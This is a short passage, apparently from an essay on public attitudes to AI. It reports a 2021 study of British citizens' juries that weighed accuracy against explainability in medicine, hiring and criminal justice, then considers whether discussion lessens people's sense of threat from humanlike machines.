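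*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (2021) reports on citizens' juries in Britain that weighed AI's accuracy against its ability to explain its decisions. The jurors put accuracy first in medicine, but gave explanations at least as much weight in hiring and criminal justice. They were judging what people needed from a decision in each setting, rather than whether they liked machines in general.

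Neither exercise tested whether discussion weakens distinctiveness threat, and discussion might not have that effect. A participant could learn that an android is safe and still want a human teacher for their children. The discussion would still have succeeded if the participant no longer gave safety as the reason.
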